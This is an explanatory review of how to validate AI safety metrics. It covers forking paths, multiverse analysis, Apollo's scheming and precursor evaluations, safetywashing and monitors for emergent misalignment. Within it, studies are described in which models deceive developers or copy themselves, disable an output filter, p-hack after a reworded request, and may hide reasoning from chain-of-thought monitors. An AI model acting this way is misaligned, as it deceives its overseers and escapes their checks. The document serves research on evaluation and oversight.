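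Test data can also be unrepresentative, for example if they are older than the development data, closely related to them, or selected in a biased way. If the next run will use a new base model, a random split of the sixty-run archive leaves test runs that are too closely related to the development runs. Removing crashed runs from the archive biases the selection, because the laboratory won't know in advance which new runs will crash.

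### Baselines that a new metric should beat

The training settings are only one of the baselines that a new metric should beat. Researchers should test the metric and each baseline on the same held-out runs.

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Average rate over all development runs | The metric has some predictive value |
| Past average for the same base model or dataset | The metric does more than recognise a family |
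| Prediction from the training settings alone | Measuring the model adds to what its settings already reveal |
| Current misbehaviour rate, during training | The metric gives information about later changes |
| Extrapolation of the ordinary training curves | The metric adds to the usual logs |

In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) show how much the simpler baselines can explain. They used nine archives of image networks with saved checkpoints, and kept all checkpoints from each run on the same side of the split. They then replayed the held-out runs, repeatedly stopping those with the lowest predicted accuracy, and compared the best remaining run with the best run in the whole group.

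In six archives, stopping the runs with the lowest current accuracy lost only about 0.5 percentage points, and no learned predictor did much better. In the other three, it lost 6.4 points on average. A predictor that used only the accuracy and loss curves reduced this to 0.5 points, and adding statistics about the weights reduced it to 0.2. Anyone comparing the full predictor only with current accuracy would have credited the weight statistics with an improvement that came mostly from the curves.

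The current value can become a worse guide to the final ranking as training continues. In one archive, Kendall's τ between the current and final rankings fell from 0.81 at epoch 10 to 0.55 at epoch 50, halfway through training.

Städeli and colleagues also warn that the weight statistics may partly reveal a network's settings. In an archive where the networks differed in width, a predictor using these statistics identified almost all the best runs, but width alone might have been enough. They did not test a predictor that received the settings directly, so they could not tell how much the weight statistics added.

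## How choices in the analysis change the answer

Researchers who have fixed the metric, split the archive suitably and chosen fair baselines still have to decide which runs to leave out, how to grade the outcome and which correlation to report. Each decision may have several defensible options, which can lead to different conclusions. An analysis path is one complete set of these decisions.

### Why a single test can mislead

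In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that a p-value can be wrong even if the researchers ran only one test and acted in good faith. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) summarises their reason, which is that the researchers chose the test after seeing the data. Different data might have led them to a different test, and the p-value doesn't account for this.

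Suppose six of the twelve datasets in the invented archive contain code and six contain ordinary text, and treat the sixty runs as independent. The researchers plot a single useless metric against the misbehaviour rates and notice that it seems to work better on the thirty code runs. This makes sense to them because they designed the metric with code in mind, so they test it on those runs alone. If it had seemed to work better on the text runs, they would have found an equally good reason to test only those.

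Researchers who test only the better-looking half of the data run one test, whichever half they choose. But that half will have a p-value below 0.05 whenever at least one half does. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the real error rate is almost twice the stated 5%.

Researchers who decide to test only the code runs after seeing a plot of the results can raise the false positive rate, even if they run a single test. This differs from p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting one that is significant. The Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because it divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which is one. The increase depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. If they would have tested the code runs whatever the plot showed, the rate is still 5%. Nobody can check this afterwards, which is one reason to register an analysis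 plan before seeing the data.

### Counting the paths

The table lists some of the choices open to a laboratory that is testing one metric on the sixty runs.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to exclude | None; crashed runs; crashed runs and those with mostly incoherent answers | 3 |
| Checkpoint for the metric | Before fine-tuning; a quarter of the way through; halfway | 3 |
| Test questions | A short hand-picked list; a longer fixed list | 2 |
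| Score below which an answer is misaligned | 20; 30; 40 | 3 |
| Correlation | Pearson; Spearman; Kendall | 3 |
| Grouping | All runs pooled; average within base models | 2 |
| Subgroup | All runs; code datasets only; all but the least affected base model | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 972 analysis paths for one metric and 48,600 for fifty. If a language model grades the answers, the wording of its prompt is another choice, and three versions of it would raise the count for one metric to 2,916. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) warns that researchers can adjust such prompts and settings until they get the result they want.

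The paths overlap heavily because they reuse the same runs, so 972 paths give far fewer than 972 independent chances of a false alarm. Even so, a short search often finds one. The software package *p-hacking-skills*, which measures the effects of such searches, includes a dataset with a true effect of exactly zero and 25,920 ways to analyse it. About 4.9% of these analyses are significant at the 5% level. On data of this kind, a program tried analyses in random order until it found a significant one or had made sixty tries. It found one 68% of the time, about as often as 22 independent tests would.

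Some choices raise the false alarm rate more than others. In the package's simulations, again with no true effect, picking the best subgroup raised it from 5% to 21%. Picking among outcomes or predictors raised it to 17%, excluding outliers to 13%, and switching between statistical tests to only 7%. For a safety metric, the definition of misbehaviour and the choice of runs therefore probably need more scrutiny than the choice between Spearman and Kendall correlations.

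### Opposed beliefs and the same data

Many-analyst experiments measure this variation by giving the same data and question to independent teams. Balaji and colleagues describe the best-known one, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees were more likely to send off darker-skinned players. The teams' estimated odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code. The agents studied how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, the researchers wrote two opposed beliefs and assigned each belief to twenty agents,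 160 in total. Both sides had the same data, question and underlying model (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

Each agent worked through ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 models to report. The agents were told to analyse the data rigorously and were not asked for a particular result.

Another agent first repaired faults in the statistical inference, and then a reviewer based on a different AI model checked each report for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly. Three people with doctoral-level statistical training also reviewed each of 40 reports, and a majority passed 31 of them. The human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly. Neither they nor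 the AI reviewer could have detected selective reporting, because they saw a description of the final analysis but not the 99 models left out.

Among the reports that passed, agents with opposed beliefs reached systematically different results on all four questions. Only the immigration question had a human comparison. In an earlier study of 42 human teams, the average estimates of teams with opposite expectations differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The agents' gap was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The agents differed much more than the people in statistical significance, with average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) that were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the people.

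Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, about 40% of the original. They shuffled the data only once, but this is still the most worrying result for anyone testing a safety metric. Two laboratories, one hoping that a metric works and one doubting it, could reach opposite conclusions about a useless metric without either making an obvious mistake.

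### Exploration and selection

The gap had two sources, both visible in the agents' logs. In the first round, the two sides had nearly identical average results on every question. The averages moved apart over the next nine rounds because the agents were trying different kinds of analysis, which Miao and colleagues call exploration bias. Each side's final reports then leaned further toward its belief than its tenth-round average did. This is selection bias, which arises when an agent chooses which of its fitted models to report. Both biases contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

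In one case, two agents saw essentially the same small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. Either response would look sensible in a published paper.

The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses based on the stock of immigrants in a country tended to give negative results, while those based on yearly flows tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

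Researchers testing a metric might check the grading if the first correlation is poor but move on if it is good. A complete log of the analyses they tried would expose selection, since anyone could compare the reported correlation with the others. It would not fully expose exploration bias, because the log would contain mostly the kinds of analysis the researchers hoped would work. To limit this bias, they could list the options before seeing any correlations, or have someone who doubts the metric draw up a second list.

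### How much pressure an agent needs

Other experiments suggest that a stated belief has much less influence. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses using four language models and three datasets: the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Each agent had to say whether the data supported a hypothesis. The prompt either described the hypothesis as plausible, as implausible or in neutral terms, or told the agent, mildly or strongly, to look for supporting evidence.

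Describing the hypothesis to agents as plausible rather than implausible only modestly changed the share of analyses that supported it. When the prompt instead told agents to search hard for support, that share was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible. An AI auditor that read the full record of each analysis rejected 53–57% of the analyses by agents told to seek support, compared with 21–23% of the others. Rejecting these analyses narrowed the gap in support but did not eliminate it.

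*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how two coding agents respond to direct requests for significant results. According to the summary in *p-hacking-skills*, the study ran 640 sessions using data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused when asked openly and called the request misconduct. When asked instead for an upper-bound estimate, to be found by exploring alternative approaches and reporting the most significant result, both complied, writing programs that ran through combinations of settings and ranked the results by significance.

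All three studies found that agents can be steered, though they differ on whether stating a belief is enough to do it. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the agents were under more pressure than that suggests. The pro-immigration prompt told the agent to approach empirical analysis from its perspective, and every round began by telling it to recall that perspective. The agents also had to fit 100 models, whereas those in the other experiment could stop when they were satisfied. Plausibly, a belief matters most when the task already requires a wide search, because the belief then influences where the agent looks and what it keeps.

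Another difference is that Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate. This can't be the full explanation, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they did the same on the immigration question. The two teams also measured different things, and an average estimate can shift without changing many yes-or-no verdicts.

Evidence from human analysts is no clearer. Bertran and colleagues cite the referee study and a 2022 report on 73 teams studying immigration, both of which found only a weak link between analysts' prior beliefs and their results. A later analysis of the immigration project compared teams with high and low confidence in the hypothesis and found the gap of 0.028.

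Changing which results are reported can be enough to change the answer. In one experiment in the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%, although the agent ran the same statistical analysis and only reported different results from it. Agents also accept respectable requests such as finding the layer at which a metric works best. A laboratory that makes this request should treat the answer as the best result selected from a search.

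### Running every path

Multiverse analysis replaces the single path with all the defensible ones. Researchers list the options for each choice, run every combination and report the whole set of results. A specification curve plots those results from lowest to highest, with a chart underneath showing which options produced each one. For the sixty runs, the laboratory could do this in four steps:

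1. Write down the options before calculating any correlations.
2. Run all 972 paths and plot the curve.
3. Record a summary of the curve, such as the median correlation.
4. Shuffle the outcomes in a way that respects the families of runs, recalculate the curve each time, and count how often the shuffled median is at least as high as the real one.

The last step gives one p-value for the metric across all the paths, so the researchers gain nothing by picking the best path. If the median correlation is 0.05 and the highest is 0.45, the high figure depends on particular choices, and the chart shows which ones.

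The list of options still needs justification. Two-thirds of the 972 paths use a rank correlation only because the table includes two rank correlations and Pearson's. The pooled and within-model correlations also belong on separate curves, because they suit different decisions. Balaji and colleagues cite critics who argue that most multiverses lack a justification for their alternatives and can become analytic "black holes". A post on Gelman's blog, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), raises a similar doubt: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?"

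A prepared list can also miss choices that matter. In the immigration project with 73 human teams, the decisions that the organisers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results. Balaji and colleagues therefore start from finished analyses. Their system extracts each decision from the code, including decisions missing from the written report, and groups equivalent ones.

By contrast, Miao and colleagues could predict from an agent's recorded choices whether its estimate would be positive. Given one positive and one negative analysis, their classifier ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. However, their instructions to the agents had named the seven kinds of choice to vary. They also split the analyses at random for this test, so near-copies from the same agent could appear in both the training and test data.

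Seeing even a few alternative results can help readers. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people the results of AI data analyses. Those who saw only one extreme result rarely suggested specific alternatives themselves, and they relied on that result more than those who also saw alternatives. Showing nine results helped little more than showing three.

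### The m-value

A p-value allows for chance in the data but takes the analysis as given. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, which keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. For a reported result t₀, it is

m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t₀) and Pr(T ≥ t₀)

T is the result of an analysis path drawn at random from the defensible ones. If the reported result also comes from a path drawn at random from them, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An m-value near 0 means that few defensible analyses give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

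The researchers estimated it from the models that their agents had logged along the way. Twenty agents with each of the two beliefs about immigration and twenty with no stated belief produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed the review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% had z-statistics between −5.3 and 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. One human report had a z-statistic of −12.2. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses had z-statistics at least that low, which gives an m-value of 0.03.

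Of 897 analyses by the 42 human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting. But it would also appear if the human teams preferred different methods from the agents, and about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had tried.

The m-value depends heavily on which analyses the agents run. Suppose a laboratory reports a correlation of 0.45 for its metric. In the agents' analyses of the archive, 10% of those using the short list of questions reach 0.45, compared with 1% of those using the long list. If the agents use the two lists equally often, 5.5% of all analyses reach 0.45 and the m-value is 0.11. If they use the long list in 90% of analyses, the m-value is 0.038. The laboratory's report would look suspicious in the second case but not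 in the first, even though the metric and the data are the same.

Miao and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the reference set with a different agent and model. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93, and for 93% of the human reports, both values fell on the same side of 0.05. A method that never gave a value below 0.05 would have matched the original for 86.5% of the reports, so the 93% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Agents built by different companies may also share habits that human analysts do not.

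The reference set also includes biased analyses that the agents tried. Agents with strong beliefs push towards extreme results, so the set contains more of them and a selectively reported result looks less unusual. Leaving out those agents would make the test stricter, but it might also leave out defensible analyses that a neutral agent rarely tries.

An unusual analysis may be the right one. For example, accounting for the five base models raised the earlier p-value for the sixty runs from 0.02 to about 0.4. If 99% of agents ignored the base models, the 1% that accounted for them properly could have the most extreme m-values. A low m-value is therefore a reason to check why an analysis differs from the others.

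### Replaying the search

If an agent did the whole analysis, the laboratory can repeat the search on shuffled outcomes, as with any automated search. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent is a program, so researchers can reset it and run it on resampled data. The repeated search includes any revisions the agent makes after seeing the outcomes, which a human analyst could not repeat afresh.

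The package *p-hacking-skills* estimates the p-value of a mechanical search as a whole by repeating the search on data without an effect. In its dataset with no effect, the best of the 25,920 analyses had a p-value of 0.001. When the search was repeated on 200 versions of the data without an effect, 63.7% of the repeats found a p-value at least that low, so the p-value of the whole search was about 0.64.

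In a small test, the correction left enough power to detect a real effect. The corrected p-value was below 0.05 on nine of ten new datasets with a true effect of 0.3, and on one of ten with no effect. The lowest uncorrected p-value was below 0.05 on eight of the ten datasets with no effect.

### Building the correction into the search

These methods correct the result after the search is over. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) applied the correction during an automated search for trading strategies. A language model proposed a strategy, software tested it on share prices from 2017 to 2021, and a second critic model used the result to guide the next proposal, for up to 100 proposals. The search could accept a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio was above the benchmark from the deflated Sharpe ratio, √V × K(N), which was recalculated after each try. Here N is the number of strategies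 tried so far, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and K(N) is the bracketed term in the earlier formula. Gençay fixed the protocol before the main runs and judged the selected strategies on later prices.

Of 37 searches with the bar, which included tests on other assets and data, 36 reported no certifiable discovery. All 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The 95% confidence interval for the later Sharpe ratio included zero for every strategy selected, with or without the bar. The bar therefore prevented many unsupported claims, but the experiment is weak evidence that it would accept a good strategy. The one strategy it accepted had a later Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

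The bar may also have been too high. By one measure, 100 strategies in these searches were equivalent to only six to eight independent ones. Using seven instead of 100 in the formula would lower the bar by about 45%. Gençay kept the full count because submitting near-copies could reduce the effective count.

Near-copies can lower the passing threshold even when every strategy is counted. Each additional strategy raises K(N) slightly, but one with an average score also reduces V, which has a larger effect. Adding mediocre strategies to a search can therefore help its best candidate pass. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

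The same could happen in a search for safety metrics. With sixty independent runs and fifty useless metrics, the bar is a correlation of about 0.30. Suppose the laboratory estimates the standard deviation of the correlations from the metrics it has tried, then adds fifty more metrics whose correlations exactly equal the average. K rises from 2.28 to 2.53, but the estimated standard deviation falls by about 30%. The bar drops to about 0.23, so a metric with a correlation of 0.25 now passes.

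Gençay derived this effect mathematically and reproduced it with a script that flooded the search with average candidates. There is less evidence that a language model would exploit it unprompted. Near-copies made up 69% of proposals when the critic could see the unprotected bar and 65% when it saw only raw performance, but each figure comes from only three searches.

Gençay tested two defences. One sets a minimum value for V, taken from earlier searches, and the other never lets the bar fall. Under the second, anyone who has found a good candidate still has a mild incentive to submit filler, because bold new attempts could raise the bar permanently. A laboratory testing metrics can more simply use the theoretical spread of correlations for useless metrics, which is 0.13 for sixty independent runs and larger for related ones. Adding mediocre metrics can then only raise the bar.

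## How safety evaluations fared when checked against later results

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines whether early-warning tests that Apollo designed in May 2024 would have predicted results on the more direct tests it released that December. Both sets of tests are for scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users.

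AI companies' frontier safety policies set out the safeguards they will apply as models become more capable. These policies often rely on precursor capabilities, which should appear before a dangerous capability, as a warning. If the dangerous capability can appear without the precursor, the company may act too late.

### Apollo's two sets of tests

The precursor tests covered self-reasoning, which is a model's ability to reason about itself, and theory of mind, which is its ability to keep track of what someone else knows. In one self-reasoning task, the model had to send an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking the word, and remove the word from the filter's list. In one theory-of-mind task, it had to use a doctor's email to order party supplies while keeping the baby's sex a surprise for the user.

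In the scheming tests, a model received a goal, then discovered that its developers or users wanted something else. The tests recorded whether it deceived or subverted them, for instance by copying itself to another server. Every test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, and the harder versions included fewer hints.

Apollo ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded the success rate. With 100 attempts, the standard error of a success rate is at most five percentage points, so the small number of models limits the analysis much more than the number of attempts does.

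A useful precursor threshold would have few misses, which are models that score below it but reach the threshold on the scheming tests. For example, a company that investigates scheming only when a model scores at least 0.3 on the precursor tests would miss a model that scores 0.2 on those tests but well above 0.1 on the scheming tests. Apollo paired each of ten precursor thresholds with each of ten scheming thresholds at each difficulty, for 300 pairs in all. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because hardly any model could reach the scheming threshold, as when it was 0.85. There were misses for many pairs in which the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold. Apollo considered the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

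The precursor scores also explained little of the variation in scheming scores. The easy precursor tests predicted scheming scores at the same difficulty level better than the medium or hard ones did. Apollo concluded that the easy versions were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Many models scored zero on the hard versions, which often depended on a single unexpected insight. In the filter task, even very capable models often failed to check whether something was changing their output.

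Hindsight makes even these results look too good. In 2024, Apollo could not have known which part of the later scheming tests would be easiest to predict, so it had no reason to rely on the easy versions. The thresholds also benefit from hindsight, because a laboratory that picked the best of 300 pairs would need to test its choice on new models.

Apollo describes the work as a research note based on a small set of tests. It thinks both parts of the set could be much better, and says that other precursor tests might not have the same problem. It also notes that the scheming tests partly measure propensity (what a model tends to do), not only what it can do. It recommends testing for the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

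### Safety scores that rise with capability

Apollo compared both sets of scores with an index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests, and only the first was statistically significant. If the 22 models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.60 to 0.92 and −0.01 to 0.71.

General capability could therefore make precursor and scheming scores correlate even if they had nothing else in common. This alone would produce a correlation of 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, which corresponds to 11% of the variation in scheming scores. The capability index explains 17%, so a precursor test that explains less than that predicts scheming scores less well than an index the company could look up.

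Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, showed how widespread the problem was among the benchmarks of the time. They calculated a capability score for 24 base models and 22 chat models, which are models further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations:

1. Put the models' scores on fourteen capability benchmarks in a table and standardise each column.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
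3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounted for 71–72%.
4. Use this combination to score each model, and correlate the scores with each safety benchmark.

The table gives some of the correlations for chat models. A positive number means that more capable models had safer scores.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
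|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common falsehoods | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Judging moral questions correctly | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Not seeking power in text-based games | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | Not flattering the user | −0.73 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.87 |

A new method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score may only have made the model more capable. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability will not solve, and that new safety benchmarks should report their correlation with capability. They still see value in measuring properties that correlate with capability, especially dangerous properties. They also warn that a low correlation can indicate a flawed dataset, and that all the correlations depend on the choice of models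 and benchmarks.

Training can also change the correlation. For a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.25 among base models and 0.55 among chat models. A relationship found in one generation of models may therefore disappear when developers change how they train the next.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. They tested only twelve models, so the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is wide, from about 0.16 to 0.90. In their data, any metric that grows with model size would have seemed to predict misalignment.

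*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks labeled as measuring the same thing rank models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks that share a label do not. The safety benchmarks would agree much more if they all measured only general capability. The paper does not treat the disagreement as proof of bad design, since many safety concepts may have several separate dimensions.

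### Testing what a metric adds

A laboratory can check whether a metric is useful beyond capability by calculating a partial correlation, which compares the parts of the metric and the outcome that capability does not explain. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used a version based on ranks:

1. Rank the models by the metric, by the outcome and by capability.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts each model's metric rank from its capability rank, and record the errors.
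3. Do the same for the outcome.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of errors.

For ordinary correlations, a single formula gives the answer:

partial r = (r_mo − r_mc × r_oc) / √((1 − r_mc²) × (1 − r_oc²))

Suppose Apollo's precursor and scheming scores had a correlation of 0.50 (an invented figure). Given the two real correlations with capability, 0.816 and 0.412, the partial correlation between the scores after controlling for capability would be 0.31. With 22 models, the partial correlation must be at least about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level, so the correlation between the scores before controlling for capability would have to be at least 0.56.

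Wang and colleagues applied their version to three safety benchmarks for tool-using AI agents. Their capability measure, which combined the knowledge tests MMLU and GPQA, had a correlation of 0.60 with success on a set of customer-service tasks. After they adjusted for capability, none of the safety scores correlated with task success more strongly than 0.23 in either direction.

That is roughly the desired result, since a safety score should not just measure competence. But the study could reliably detect only partial correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it cannot rule out a moderate correlation.

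One of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, did add information about a safety outcome. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After the adjustment, its safety score had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement does not show that AgentHarm predicts safety in general.

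In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave less safely, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. The correlation with capability also depends on how a benchmark calculates its score. On R-Judge, where models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised.

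Adjusting for capability is only as good as the measure of capability. MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use, so a metric could appear to add information beyond capability just because it reflects those abilities. In the hypothetical archive of sixty runs, a laboratory can avoid most of this problem by comparing runs of the same base model, which all start with the same capability.

Fine-tuning can still damage some of those models more than others. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment to exclude changes that reflect lost capability, and compare each harmful dataset with a matched benign one. Without such controls, a metric that only detects damage could appear to predict misalignment.

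### Repeating an old result on new models

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern that disappeared when they included more models. In their first seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. This could easily have been explained as a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Among randomly chosen groups of seven from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

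The correlation between MMLU scores and recognising safe records also weakened, from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for twenty. The researchers wrote down hypotheses before each stage, but they planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the whole analysis exploratory.

Repeating a published safety experiment on newer models makes the same check and takes little work, particularly if the original code still runs. Nobody could have fitted the original conclusions to models that did not yet exist. A metric that predicted deception in 2024 models should be tested on 2026 models before anyone relies on it.

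However, a different result can be hard to interpret. A newer model may have been trained on the original paper and behave differently because it recognises the scenario. Researchers can reduce this risk by also testing new, private versions of the scenario. They should rerun some of the original models too, because small differences in code or settings could otherwise look like a change between generations. Rerunning them is difficult when outsiders can use the models only over the internet and companies alter or withdraw them, which is a good reason to archive the full answers as well as the scores.

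### Predicting misalignment across fine-tuning runs

Existing models differ in size, training data and developer, so comparing them makes it hard to tell which difference a metric responds to. This is easier to tell in fine-tuning experiments, where researchers can keep the base model the same and change only the data. Two recent studies tested predictors on runs that the researchers had not used to build them.

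Chen and colleagues, whose forecaster reads the training data before fine-tuning begins, assembled more than 5,000 cases from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each run supplied at most 16 cases, so there were at least 313 runs. As noted earlier, the forecaster gave the higher risk to the bad case in a pair about 80% of the time, in a final test of 426 cases.

Simpler approaches did much worse. On the same measure, the best of the leading language models scored 65% when asked directly for a forecast, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 45%. Forecasts based only on how often the base model already chose the misaligned answer scored 41%, which is worse than guessing.

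The forecaster's probabilities were only moderately informative. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the case turned out badly, 0 if not), so lower is better. About 22% of the test cases turned out badly, so forecasting 22% every time would score 0.172. The forecaster scored 0.134, an improvement of about a fifth.

The 426 cases also amount to fewer than 426 independent tests, because they come from five models and could represent as few as 27 runs. The outcome was how often a model chose the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, and it may behave differently in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the models often did better on those questions, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear.

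In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used activations instead. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave the base model opposing instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore all safety constraints, and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations had moved in each direction. A predictor fitted separately for each model estimated the misalignment rate from the seven measurements and raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%.

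The researchers fitted the predictors on 48 runs, from four models, four datasets and three random seeds. They then tested them on 36 runs of the same models with three new datasets. The monitor missed four (1.8%) of the 217 checkpoints with a measured misalignment rate above 6%, and raised five false alarms on the other 251. A monitor based on the training loss missed 47%, and one based on seven random directions missed 44%.

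These results are much stronger than those of Chen and colleagues, but the task was easier. The base models were familiar, and the monitor tracked training as it happened. It also gave little advance notice. Of the 24 runs that became misaligned, four triggered the alarm before the misalignment rate passed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four later. A laboratory can therefore use the monitor to decide when to run a full evaluation, but not to predict a run's outcome before the behaviour appears.

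All 24 of those runs used one of two datasets of bad professional advice, and the third new dataset, of number sequences, did not make any model misaligned. So someone could have separated the dangerous runs from the safe ones by reading the data. To address this, Nghiem and colleagues did another 24 runs with the same prompts but either dangerous or harmless answers. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the others.

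New base models were a harder test. Without recalibration, the same type of predictor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model, though it worked well on another large model, Phi-4. Refitting it on Qwen runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning. Testing only on new datasets would not have revealed either weakness.

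Other work describes patterns that might help with prediction. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answers to individual questions will be afterwards. This could help a laboratory choose which questions to ask, but predicting which runs will go wrong is a different task. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance, so they recommend testing intermediate checkpoints.

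### Predicting whether a model can be monitored

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the check works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how the stages of a model's development affect two indirect measures of how revealing its reasoning is: how well the model can solve problems without writing down any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows.

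The ability to reason without writing improved with lower perplexity, meaning the base model predicted text better, and with some changes to the model's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that future models will probably be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence linking perplexity to unwritten reasoning and urges all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

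Perplexity is an attractive candidate metric because a laboratory knows it before fine-tuning begins. But it measures general capability, so it would probably correlate with almost any skill, including reasoning without writing out the steps. To show that it predicts monitoring failures, researchers would need to measure how often a monitor misses real misbehaviour and check whether perplexity predicts those misses better when combined with an ordinary capability score than the score does alone.

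### What a few dozen existing models can show

Comparing existing models is a good way to find faults in a metric. A single model that schemes without triggering the precursor test shows that the test can fail to warn of scheming. Wang and colleagues did not need a correlation to find a fault in R-Judge's headline score, because always answering "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

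Showing that a metric works is much harder. With 22 independent models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.57 or higher. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 would take about 85 models. Many models also share a developer, data or training methods, which reduces the effective sample size, as it did for runs from the same base model. In Wang and colleagues' data, leaving out a single developer changed the correlation from 0.02 to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on which developer was left out.

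Newer models tend to be more capable than older ones, but they have also had different safety training and may be better at recognising tests. If they scheme more often, a comparison across models cannot show which of these differences is responsible, even if it includes more models of the same kind. Fine-tuning experiments can vary one factor at a time, but they usually use smaller models and artificial data.

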